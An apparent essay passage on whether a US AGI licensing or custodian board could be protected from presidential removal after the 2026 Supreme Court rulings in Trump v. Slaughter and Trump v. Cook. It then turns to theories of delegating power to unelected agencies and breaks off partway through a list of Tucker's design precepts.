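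CAISSI is a poor guide to how the licensing board would fare, because it never had the board's legal protections. The Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department, but "independent" can mean little more there than having a separate office. The episode does show how informal political direction can be. A request to staff needs no new law or published order, and the public learned of this one only because former officials spoke about it.

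### When independence exists only on paper

Objectors who say that voters cannot influence an insulated board may be assuming an independence that exists only in law. If the president can steer the board through its budget, its appointments or private pressure, an elected official still has some control over it. But voters cannot easily use that control, because they do not know whose decision they are judging. Hanretty and Koop note that politicians can use an agency's insulation to shift responsibility and blame onto it. A president who privately pressed the board to approve a model could then blame the board if the model caused harm. Voters would have less control than if a cabinet secretary had openly signed the licence.

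Defenders of an AGI authority may also be promising independence that exists only on paper. They offer rules that outlast an administration and protection from favouritism. A statute can make both more likely by providing long terms of office and separate funding, but it cannot give a new authority the age of an established agency or create a political culture in which presidents leave regulators alone. It could at least require the board to publish every contact with the White House and the companies about a pending licence. This would not stop the pressure, but it would let Congress and the press ask about those contacts.

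Some regulators also have more independence than their statutes grant, as Germany's financial regulator did in Maggetti's study. An AI board could gain this kind of independence if its staff understood the models and nobody in the White House did. The president would then depend on the board to tell him what the models could do, so giving him the right to fire its members would restore less elected control than it seemed to.

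## The argument that all executive power must answer to the president

The Supreme Court thinks officials answer to voters only because the president can fire them. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The FTC's statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told the two that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) rests on the unitary executive doctrine, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone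 who exercises it.

The argument runs as follows:

1. The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one president.
2. Anyone who carries out a law against private parties is using that power.
3. The president controls such people only if he can remove them at will.
4. Only then do they answer to the president, and the president to the people.

Roberts begins with the 1780s, when most American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent. The framers of the Constitution had seen that arrangement fail and chose a single president. Alexander Hamilton defended the choice, arguing that putting several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Officers were meant to assist the president, and Roberts reasons that they would not be doing so if they could use his power against his wishes.

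### From 1789 to *Slaughter*

The First Congress had to decide who could remove the head of the new Department of Foreign Affairs. Some members of the House thought the Senate had to consent, and others thought Congress could choose the rule. James Madison's group held that the Constitution had already given the power to the president. The House deleted a clause that seemed to grant the president the power and adopted one that assumed he had it, which lawyers call the Decision of 1789.

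In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president must be able to remove those "for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court unanimously upheld a law limiting the president's power to fire FTC commissioners. It described their work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" and found that they exercised no part of the executive power. Congress then created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

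The Court then undercut the reasoning of *Humphrey's* but kept its result. *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld protection for an independent counsel who investigated high officials, but the Court remarked that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) struck down a double layer of protection for the members of an accounting regulator, and *Seila Law* (2020) struck down protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By 2026 *Humphrey's* covered little more than commissions like the FTC, and *Slaughter* overruled what remained.

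### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, disputes each step. The Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment. In her view, having one president rather than a council does not show what power he has over his subordinates. Congress creates their offices, and the English Parliament often limited whom the Crown could dismiss. Hamilton, who wanted a single strong executive, also wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts answers that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton counted removal as part of the executive power.

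Roberts and Sotomayor also read the Decision of 1789 differently. Sotomayor thinks the House decided only that the Senate had no part in removals, and left open whether Congress could limit the grounds for them. She cites scholars who reached that conclusion even though they broadly favour the majority's view of the presidency. Roberts sees no difference between the two questions because, in his view, Congress cannot limit a power that belongs to the president. Madison did say that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" that power. But the clause that became law settled only who would keep the department's papers if the president removed its head, so it is weak evidence on whether Congress can require cause for removal.

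Sotomayor mostly accepts that regulators exercise executive power, but denies that this decides the case. She argues that since *Morrison*, the question had been whether a restriction stops the president from doing his constitutional job. Roberts wants a firmer rule, that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". His rule is less firm than it sounds, because on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, which can fine banks. The majority explains that exception by history.

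Sotomayor's reply on control rests partly on evidence that presidents already influence the FTC. A president names its chair, influences its budget and could always dismiss a commissioner for neglect or malfeasance. The agency's priorities changed noticeably between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, although its commissioners were protected from dismissal at will throughout. Among European regulators, too, legal independence is only loosely connected to actual independence. Still, a president's influence can fall short of control. When Trump named a new chair on his first day back in office, three of the five commissioners were Democrats, and they kept their majority until the former chair resigned a few weeks later.

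She agrees that answering to the people matters, but she counts stability and impartiality as constitutional values too. She quotes Justice Joseph Story, who feared in 1833 that an unlimited power of removal could turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president".

### Whom voters can blame

The constitutional claim can be true even if the democratic claim is false, and vice versa. If the Constitution forbids for-cause protection, it does so even where the protection would serve voters well, and only an amendment or a later Court can change that. If insulation is undemocratic, it is also undemocratic in countries with quite different constitutions. *Slaughter* settles the constitutional claim in the United States for now, but six justices have no special authority on the democratic claim, which depends on how voters, presidents and legislators behave.

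The democratic claim, as Roberts puts it, is that people should know whom to thank when officials use power well, and "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when they use it badly. Suppose the licensing board votes four to three to approve a model that criminals then use to shut down hospitals. The previous president appointed three of the four members who voted in favour. The current president says, truthfully, that he could not have stopped them, and angry voters have nobody to vote against. If he could have dismissed the members at will, he would be responsible for the result, because he would have chosen to keep them.

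This argument is stronger than critics of the ruling tend to allow, because a president who can fire the board's members also can't press them in private and then deny responsibility for what they decide. But the power to fire helps voters much less when the reasons for a decision stay secret, as they did with the export-control order against Anthropic.

Roberts adds that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics. He quotes a 2001 article by Kagan, then a law professor, which argued that insulating administration from the president "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority over the insulated activities". An agency without the president's protection still needs money from Congress and has to face its committees. Kagan joined the dissent in *Slaughter*, but the two positions are not necessarily inconsistent, since one can expect Congress to gain influence without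 thinking that the Constitution forbids it.

The likeliest reason that would be a loss for democracy, even though voters elect Congress too, is that the influence belongs to particular members. If the chairman of a budget committee pressed the licensing board to approve a company with a large data centre in his district, most Americans would never have a chance to vote against him. The passages Roberts quotes assert that this tends to happen, but he doesn't measure how often it does.

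One reply to the blame argument is that a presidential vote covers every issue at once. Of 100 voters, 60 might want the board to refuse a licence that the president favours. If 55 prefer him on the economy and only four of those switch sides over AI, he still wins by 51 to 49 and the licence goes ahead. But elections to Congress also bundle issues, so the reply gives a reason to doubt how much elections control any regulator and does little to show that Congress should have the influence instead.

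A more specific problem is that voters cannot vote out a second-term president, because the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump was in his second term when he dismissed Slaughter. Voters can still punish a president's party at the midterms or the next presidential election, and he may care about that, but this threat is weaker than the one Roberts describes. Most of it would not apply to a licence granted in the last year of a presidency.

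Sotomayor replies, also on democratic grounds, that elected politicians chose this insulation. Congress has created commissions with removal protection since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents accepted the practice. She admits that neither she nor the majority knows whether the new arrangement will work better, and concludes that politicians who must face voters should make that judgement. Roberts answers that a popular practice can still be unconstitutional. The Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, although Congress had adopted nearly 300 such provisions.

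That answers the constitutional point but not the democratic one. A better democratic answer is that the Congress of 1914 bound voters who never elected it, and that its laws are hard to repeal. This objection has little force against a new AGI authority, because most of the officials who created it would still be in office, but it would grow stronger as the authority aged.

### Gorsuch on experts and inherited powers

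Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about how the agencies became so powerful. He traced the idea behind them to Woodrow Wilson, James Landis and other scholars of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. They admired the Prussian bureaucracy and wanted technical experts to govern free of political control, with legislative and judicial powers as well as executive ones. Wilson wrote of people who were "selfish, ignorant, timid, stubborn, or foolish", and compared their interference in administration to a rustic handling delicate machinery.

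According to Gorsuch, the agencies never quite got the neutral experts they were supposed to have. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, was a former congressman who had lost a race for the Senate. He seems to have got his seat on the FTC through loyalty to the Republican party, and perhaps through his ties to timber interests that the commission had investigated, and he then proved very hard to remove.

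The rest of Gorsuch's concurrence should trouble people who welcomed the ruling. Congress gave these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, possibly because it believed that no president could command them, but the ruling now lets presidents do so. Gorsuch imagines a business out of favour with the White House that survives an investigation by the communications regulator, only to face a new FTC rule against its trade practices, a workplace-safety case and a prosecution for a crime that the securities regulator has just defined. Congress granted these powers by simple majorities, but a president would probably veto a bill to take them back. Gorsuch wants the courts to return legislative power to Congress and judicial power to judges, but until they do, the ruling leaves much of that power with the president.

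### What the licensing board could still do

A board that refuses a company permission to train or release a model is clearly executing a law against a private party. After *Slaughter*, courts would almost certainly let the president dismiss members who held that power. The board's supporting powers need separate analysis.

The board would have to write rules defining which models need a licence and what safeguards those models must have. The Supreme Court treats making binding rules for private conduct as an exercise of executive power, even when Congress lets the agency decide most of their content.

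If the board held its own hearings and fined a company for an unlicensed release, it would also be exercising executive power. One possible exception is a separate tribunal that only hears appeals about licences, because the Court left undecided whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. Relying on this exception would be risky, since Sotomayor points out that the majority never explains why such bodies should be treated differently.

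The discretion to sue a company on behalf of the United States is at the core of executive power, and under the opinion, officials protected from removal cannot hold it.

**Advising** is the safest function to insulate from presidential control. Roberts writes that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and all six justices in the majority joined that passage. Seven members with protected ten-year terms could study frontier models, report to Congress and recommend that someone else refuse a licence.

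The opinion does not mention testing of AI models, and whether the president must control a testing body probably depends on what follows from a test. A body that examined models companies volunteered, and sent its findings to Congress, would look much like an adviser. If it could force companies to hand over their models, the case would be harder. Roberts cites an earlier ruling that investigative and informative powers may merely assist Congress, but elsewhere he treats investigation as executive when an agency uses it to enforce the law. If a failed test automatically blocked a model's release, the body would in effect be licensing models, whatever the statute called it. Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies now likely to come under presidential control. She may be overstating the danger, but a testing body's independence would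 not be secure.

Under this argument, the licensing board could therefore survive only as an expert body that can tell Congress a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release. That would meet much of the democratic objection, because an official whom the president can remove would decide whether to stop a release, and the president would answer for the decision. But it would also give up most of the protection against favouritism that made insulating the board from the president attractive.

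Congress could give the full licensing board for-cause protection anyway, but supporters of insulation would probably end up worse off than if there were no board. In earlier cases the Court struck down the unlawful protection and left the agency in place with its powers intact, a practice Roberts refers to with approval. If it did the same here, the president would control a licensing power that Congress had granted on the understanding that he would not. Congress could try to prevent this by writing into the statute that the board's powers lapse if its protection is struck down.

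### What Congress can still require

Some checks do not depend on removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a legal analysis written for members of Congress, lists several. Congress can take back an agency's powers, reorganise or abolish the agency, or split it up and distribute its work. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress could extend the confirmation requirement to lower-ranking officers. Congress can also set procedures that an agency must follow before acting. It can require a quorum, so that an agency with too many empty seats cannot act, or a supermajority vote, which on a politically balanced commission means winning over someone from the minority party.

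The obvious choice for a new authority is to split the work. A body protected from removal could test and advise, while an official whom the president can remove grants the licences. The statute could require that official to wait for the test results and to give written reasons for departing from them. The president would still control the decision, but these requirements would make it harder for him to make it quietly.

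Supermajority rules are more fragile. Suppose that no more than four of the board's seven members may belong to one party, and that any decision takes five votes. The larger party then needs at least one vote from the smaller party. But a president who can fire members at will can dismiss all three of the smaller party's members, leaving four people, too few to make any decision. The FTC's rule limiting each party to three of the five seats did not stop Trump from removing both remaining Democrats.

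If companies need the board's approval before they release a model, a paralysed board blocks every release, so a president friendly to the industry has good reason to keep the minority members. If companies may release models unless the board objects, paralysis lets every release through, and the same president might welcome it. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures can leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. Because the default rule determines whether inaction blocks frontier AI releases or allows them, it may matter more than the size of the majority.

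### The FTC and the accuracy of AI

On 1 July 2026, two days after the ruling, the FTC proposed a policy on how its ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a system's output away from what they reasonably expect, even if it does so to obey a state law such as Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The company might avoid the problem by honestly disclosing the model's aims. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said that federal law impliedly overrides a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

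Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to a White House executive order that told the FTC to explain how the ban applies when developers alter outputs because of state law. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0, with three of the five seats empty. Their chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is now also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the final policy should advance Trump's goal of expanding American dominance in AI.

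Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, treats the proposal as one of the first visible signs of how the ruling is changing the agency. That is hard to show, because Trump signed the order in December 2025, about six months before the ruling, and had removed the Democratic commissioners well before that. The Court had also let Slaughter's dismissal stand while it considered her case, so the remaining commissioners already had good reason to think the president could fire them. A chairman who shared Trump's views might have written the same policy even with full protection from removal. The episode is better evidence of what presidential control of an AI regulator looks like than of what *Slaughter* caused.

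Critics object to both the substance and the legal theory of the FTC's AI policy proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Branch notes that the FTC's statute never expressly overrides state law, and that the agency has usually worked alongside state consumer protection. He also expects the method to outlast this administration, since a progressive FTC could use it against state laws it considered too weak.

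By Roberts's standard, the system worked, because the president gave a public order, the agency followed it, and voters who dislike the result know whose policy it is. But the policy targets a law passed by Colorado's elected legislature, and Coloradans can vote out their legislators much more easily than they can change the FTC. Commissioners protected from removal might have sided with the president anyway, but they could have refused without losing their jobs.

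## Whether an AGI authority could share the Federal Reserve's exemption

On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that a president needs a serious reason to dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Fed is so far the only exception to the rule that presidents may fire the heads of executive agencies at will. Advocates of an insulated AGI authority in the United States therefore have good reason to argue that it would resemble the Fed.

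### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

President Biden appointed Lisa Cook to the Fed's seven-member Board of Governors in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. By law a president may remove a governor only "for cause", a phrase the statute does not define. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed houses in both Michigan and Georgia as her principal residence, which can earn a borrower a lower interest rate. President Trump called for her resignation within half an hour of the accusation appearing online and announced her dismissal five days later. No president had tried to remove a Fed governor before. Cook denies fraud and says Trump tried to fire her because he wanted lower interest rates.

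Cook sued, and a trial judge kept her in office. The government asked the Supreme Court to let the dismissal take effect while the lawsuit continued. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices refused. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority, as he had in *Slaughter*.

The government argued that only the president could judge whether he had cause. Roberts replied that courts can review the question. He thought the government's definition of cause was too broad, because it covered any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. He thought Cook's was too narrow, because it would have excluded everything she did in private before taking office. He set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Without that threshold, he reasoned, a governor would have in mind when she voted that any misstep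 could get her removed.

Roberts also held that Cook should have had notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The Court had said in 1901 that an officer with a fixed term must get both, and Congress wrote the Federal Reserve Act twelve years later. The president need only explain the evidence, offer some way to respond and set a deadline, and the whole exchange can take place on paper. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" met none of these requirements.

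The ruling that judges may keep a Federal Reserve governor in office until her lawsuit ends would matter most to an AI regulator. Without that protection, a president who removed a board member could get the licence he wanted within weeks, while her lawsuit might take years. If she won, she would get back pay, but the model would have been released long before.

### What has happened since

The justices did not decide whether Cook's mortgages amount to cause for removal, and Roberts wrote that Trump was free to try again. Three weeks later the administration dropped its appeal, and both sides asked to return the case to the trial court, according to Raw Story's *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown* (2026). Law360's *Trump Renews Bid To Oust Fed's Cook Over Mortgage Claims* reported that the White House told Cook in August that Trump was considering removing her again.

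In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" to hold a private hearing and publish the transcript. Its members are his chief economic adviser, his choice to lead the employment discrimination agency and his pick for labour secretary. President Taft had used a panel of the same name before deciding whether to fire two customs appraisers, and Roberts had cited Taft's panel as an example of more process than the law requires. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported on 17 November that Cook would not attend. Her lawyer called Trump's panel a façade for a decision already made, and the White House had warned that it might hold her absence against her. Both sides had by then asked the judge to pause the case until after the hearing, which was set for 14 December according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook*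 (2026).

For-cause protection had therefore kept Cook in her seat for almost 15 months after her dismissal, and no court had decided whether she deserved to lose it. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026) notes that during that time the Fed raised interest rates against Trump's wishes, under a chairman he had appointed. The episode is good evidence that legal protection can delay a determined president, but it is too early to say whether it can stop one.

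### Why the Fed is an exception

Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that protecting Fed governors from removal was unconstitutional, a claim the government had never made. Roberts answered him with the history of two early banks. The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, with directors who answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton had argued that the bank would lose its credit if people suspected politicians of manipulating it. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors.

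Roberts concedes that the Fed is far more powerful than either bank. He thinks it is enough that the Fed follows the same principle, that politicians should not interfere in monetary policy (the control of interest rates and the money supply).

Thomas objects that the two banks were only banks, with no legal power over anyone. The Fed's governors write rules for commercial banks, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking reporting requirements, and can ban individuals from the industry, all of which is executive power under *Slaughter*. Just Security's *The Federal Reserve Exception to the Slaughter Rule* adds that the modern counterparts of the First Bank are the Fed's 12 regional banks, which private banks own. The Board of Governors, on which Cook sits, is a regulator. Hamilton also wanted the treasury secretary, whom the president could dismiss, to inspect the First Bank as often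 as necessary.

Roberts's main reply is that people at the time called the First Bank the "great regulating wheel" of the financial system. But the bank regulated other banks only by doing business with them, so Thomas has the stronger argument on this point.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, finds *Cook* in "serious tension" with that decision. Citing Justice Sotomayor's *Slaughter* dissent, she asks how history can support both a rule without exceptions and an exception. She also asks whether all the Fed's regulatory powers are close enough to monetary policy to qualify for the exception. But she objects mainly that the Court decided a question the government had expressly waived.

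Sotomayor and the other two *Slaughter* dissenters voted with Roberts in *Cook*, but for a different reason. They think Congress may protect both Fed governors and trade commissioners, so they question why monetary policy should be the only field to qualify. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Kavanaugh's reasons were partly practical, since he feared turmoil in the world economy if investors thought a president could replace several governors at once. An exemption that depends on two justices is a weak basis for a new agency, which would probably spend years in court before anyone knew whether its protection was valid.

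### The test for other bodies

*Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect officials who perform "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch", and indicated that the practice of the earliest Congresses would count as evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) infers that the Court might look for a founding-era model that justifies independence. On that reading, a new body could be independent only if the executive branch did not traditionally perform its function and some early institution performed a similar one free of presidential control.

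A footnote in *Cook* suggests a further limit. Roberts upheld the Fed with its existing powers, but did not say that Congress could add regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". That would make it hard for Congress to give the Fed the job of licensing AI. A rule about the models that banks use to move money might be close enough to monetary policy, but a general power to license frontier models almost certainly would not be.

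**The licensing board** fails the first test on its face, because it gives orders to private companies. The best counterargument is that until 2026 the companies themselves decided when to release their models, so the function has a history outside the executive branch. *Cook* slightly supports this argument, since Roberts accepted private banks as the model for a public body. But a company's decision to hold back its own product is not a precedent for a government board overruling that company. The tradition is also only a few years old. And if the board refused a licence because a model could help foreign hackers, it would be making a national-security judgement as well as enforcing a law, which would give the president a second claim to control it.

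A board that regulated nobody would have a better chance of sharing the Fed's exemption. Suppose Congress paid for a large public data centre and let seven protected members decide who could use it. A drug company they turned down would lose a benefit but could still run any model on its own machines. The First Bank likewise chose its borrowers and could not command anyone, so in this respect the computing board would resemble it more closely than the Fed's Board of Governors does. The computing board could also promote safety by giving computing time only to developers who agreed to outside testing.

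This is probably the strongest case for an exemption, but it has three weaknesses. First, Roberts's rule about carrying out laws against private parties does not place everything else outside executive power. The official in *Myers* was a postmaster, and running a public data centre is a lot like running a post office. Second, the early banks had private shareholders, and the investors most interested in a computing board would be the AI companies. Third, the board would have little control over the developers that matter most, because a company with its own data centres could ignore it.

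The custodian board could make a similar argument. It would run its own system, as the First Bank ran its own business, and would not need to give orders to anyone. Hamilton wanted the bank's directors to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which arose when the government was short of money. A president with sole use of the most capable AI would face stronger temptations.

Running an AGI system would combine functions that have historically been treated very differently, since the same model might design drugs and plan a cyberattack. The First Congress placed war and foreign affairs in departments that it called executive. According to Just Security, it deliberately withheld that label from the Treasury, and James Madison thought some of the Treasury's work was partly judicial. The founding-era evidence that supports an independent bank therefore counts against an independent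 body with a military role. The president is also commander-in-chief, and the current Supreme Court seems very unlikely to let seven people he cannot dismiss decide whether the armed forces may use the country's best system.

Congress could confine the custodian board to civilian work. The president would then want a military system of his own, and if he got one as capable as the board's, the board would no longer keep decisive AI out of one person's hands. Alternatively, Congress could let him take over the board's system in an emergency. That might satisfy a court, but the president would decide what counted as an emergency, and the board would lose its independence when it was most needed.

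No early American institution controlled access to a dangerous general-purpose technology, so supporters of either board would have to state the historical principle more broadly. Just Security suggests that some public goals need nonpartisan administration and that Congress may choose which. AI safety would easily fit that principle, but so would consumer protection, and the Federal Trade Commission lost in *Slaughter*. A principle broad enough to cover an AGI authority would undo most of that decision, which gives the present Court a reason to reject it, though a future Court could adopt it for the same reason.

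### The trouble with a partial exemption

Congress might try to combine a protected function, such as allocating computing power, with an unprotected one, such as licensing. The Fed has already faced a version of this problem, because a Trump White House order seeks to put its bank regulation under presidential oversight while leaving monetary policy alone. Brookings' *Can the Federal Reserve be split in two?*, written before the June rulings, explains why Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor who teaches law at Harvard, thinks such a division cannot work.

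The same governors regulate banks and set interest rates. Suppose a governor votes for stricter bank rules and higher interest rates. A president who wants lower rates could dismiss her, cite the bank rules as his reason, and replace her with someone who votes for lower rates. A court would have to work out which of her votes motivated him, and he would have a strong incentive to hide it. Tarullo concludes that the only durable solution is to protect governors from dismissal in all their functions. *Cook* does that for the Fed's existing powers, but the footnote leaves a boundary for future cases. Just Security expects companies to test it by suing the next time the Fed issues a rule with no direct link to interest rates.

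An AI board with mixed functions would be even easier to attack than the Fed, because it would lack the Fed's century of practice. If the president could fire a member over a licensing decision, he could also remove her vote on computing power. Congress could avoid this only by giving the two jobs to different people, but then the members protected from removal would again be unable to stop a release.

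### A reason or a piece of history

The Fed explains itself more than most agencies do. Congress set its goals (maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates) and questions its chair about them. The committee that sets interest rates announces each decision the same day and names the members who voted against it. It has long published minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts after about five years. The chair also takes questions from reporters, one of whom asked in October whether the Fed would have any part in Cook's hearing.

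Fed officials testify to Congress, and the Fed publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings and, after five years, the transcripts. Elected politicians still have little control over it. The Fed sets its own budget, and representatives of the regional banks vote on interest rates alongside the governors. An AI board could testify and publish minutes fairly easily. Publishing transcripts would be harder, because a detailed discussion of how to defeat a model's safeguards might still be dangerous after five years.

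Whether the exemption should extend further depends on why the Fed has it. Besides citing history, Roberts argues that governments often prefer short-term gains to long-term growth, so they would be tempted to misuse control of the money supply. Justice Jackson makes the same point in her concurrence. If that reason is sufficient, it may cover AI licensing too, since the profits and publicity from a new model arrive at once and some of the harm may come after the next election. But it would also cover many other agencies, and the Court has just ruled that their members can have no such protection. The legal distinction between the Fed and the trade commission therefore rests mostly on history, specifically that Congress chartered a bank in 1791.

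An 18th-century precedent is a poor democratic argument for the Fed, and the lack of one is an equally poor argument against an AGI authority, because precedent doesn't show whether voters would be better off with an insulated board.

The early banks had charters that expired. Congress let the first bank's charter lapse in 1811 and chartered a second bank five years later. In 1832 Andrew Jackson vetoed an extension for the second bank, called it a tool of the rich, and easily won re-election. Roberts presents this history as a warning and lists the financial panics that followed, from 1837 to 1907. It also shows, though, voters getting rid of an independent institution they disliked, which critics say they could not do with an AGI authority. Congress could give the authority a charter of, say, ten years, so that its independence ended unless elected politicians renewed it. But in the charter's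 last year or two, the board would have strong reasons to please the politicians about to vote on its renewal.

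## Which decisions elected governments may delegate

Democracies already give a good deal of power to unelected officials, including judges, central bankers and medicines regulators. Political scientists and economists have proposed several tests for which decisions a government may delegate.

*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines a non-majoritarian body as a public body that has its own specialised powers and is neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. The licensing board and the custodian board would both qualify. Politicians usually create such bodies for some mix of reasons, which are to make their promises believable, to get expert help, to save time on detailed rules, and to let someone else take the blame for unpopular decisions. Not all of these reasons justify delegation, and the wish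 to avoid blame plainly does not.

### Legitimacy from voters and from results

*Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) distinguishes two grounds on which people accept government decisions they dislike. A government has input legitimacy when citizens participate and it responds to what they want, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems. An elected legislature can claim both, but an insulated board has little input legitimacy of its own and depends mostly on results.

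Scharpf thinks neither kind can fully replace the other. He also thinks the need for justification grows with the interests at stake, so a board that sets plug standards needs less than one that can shut down a company's main product. In his account, independent agencies remain acceptable partly because an ordinary law can reverse their decisions or end their independence.

Output legitimacy is also weakest after a disaster, when a body most needs it, because voters who accepted the board for its results have no other reason to keep accepting it. Scharpf (2017) later wrote that arguments from results had lost much of their force during the European Union's crises.

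### Efficiency and redistribution

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argues that elected politicians may delegate decisions about efficiency but should keep decisions that take from some people to give to others. A rule is efficient, in the strict economic sense, if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. He reasons that experts can make such rules without a vote on each one because nobody loses.

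Few rules leave no one worse off. Scharpf argues that any regulation of competition creates winners and losers among the competitors, and that opening Europe's monopoly services to competition helped consumers but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Refusing an AI licence would likewise protect hospitals from cyberattacks but cost the developer's shareholders a lot of money and perhaps delay a new drug.

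In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, Majone (1998) argues that when an agency's decision has serious effects outside its field, only elected politicians should settle the conflict of values, and they should do so openly. This makes his limit on delegation easier to apply. The board could make a safety decision that costs somebody money, but it could not choose who should pay.

### When officials outperform politicians

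Economists have also asked whether appointed officials or politicians would do a task better. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini assume that a policy's result is the sum of the policymaker's talent, her effort and luck, and that others see only the result. They also assume that an appointed official wants her professional peers to think her as talented as possible, while a politician wants a result just good enough for re-election.

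If talent varies between people with variance T and luck has variance N, the reward for a little extra effort is:

official: T / (T + N)

politician: 0.40 / √(T + N)

These formulas give a good reputation and elected office the same value of 1. If N is also 1, then on an easy task, where T is 0.25, the official's reward is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36, so the politician works harder. On a hard task, where T is 4, the official's reward is 0.80 and the politician's is 0.18, so the official works harder. Good results on a hard task are strong evidence of talent, which gives the official a strong reason to produce them. The politician has less reason to try because her re-election depends more on her talent.

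Licensing frontier AI is a hard task that almost nobody has done before, which favours the official. But if luck outweighs everything else and N rises to 100, both rewards fall to about 0.04. The official's advantage therefore depends on whether her peers can interpret her results.

The model supports Majone's line less than one might expect. A politician who has to divide a sum among three voters gives half each to two of them and nothing to the third. She can then put in less effort, since she has to please only two people. An official instructed to divide the money equally would serve voters better. Alesina and Tabellini mention an independent commission in India that shares revenue among the states by set criteria and has followed its stated aims of fairness more closely than a second commission made up of politicians. But if nobody can trust the official to be fair, cautious voters may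 prefer the politician, who at least has to include a majority.

An earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* has a longer list of criteria, some of which conflict when applied to AI. Small, powerful interests have a great deal at stake, which favours giving decisions to officials. But the public may change its mind and losers may need compensation, which favours leaving them to politicians.

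### Tucker's principles

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out the most demanding test for delegation in his book *Unelected Power*. In a lecture on the book, also titled *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) called expertise "necessary but not sufficient" for independence. His reason is that experts can advise a politician in public and leave the decision to her.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his principles. A legislature should create an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if the task meets all seven **delegation criteria**:

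1. Legislators can state the goal.
2. The task concerns a major cost to society, and people's preferences about it are reasonably stable.
3. Politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to stick to the agreed policy.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
5. The agency will not make big choices about who gains and who loses, choices about society's values, or choices that noticeably shift political power.
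6. Legislative committees can oversee the agency's work and, separately, judge whether the whole arrangement is succeeding.
7. Society can give the agency's leaders enough esteem to keep them loyal to the goal.

Five **design precepts** cover how to build the agency:

1. Purposes and powers: legislators set a goal that they and the public can understand and monitor, and rank the goals if there are several. The agency must not restrict liberties more than the goal requires, create crimes, prosecute people or impose ruinous fines. Its leaders need secure jobs and freedom from frequent budget votes. If politicians can overrule them, the law must say so, and any overruling must be public.
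2. Procedures: a committee deliberates and each member has one vote. Terms are long and staggered, and no single politician can fill the committee with allies. The agency avoids concentrating power internally, follows the rule of law and keeps some separation between writing rules and judging cases.
3. Operating principles: the agency publishes how it plans to use its discretion.
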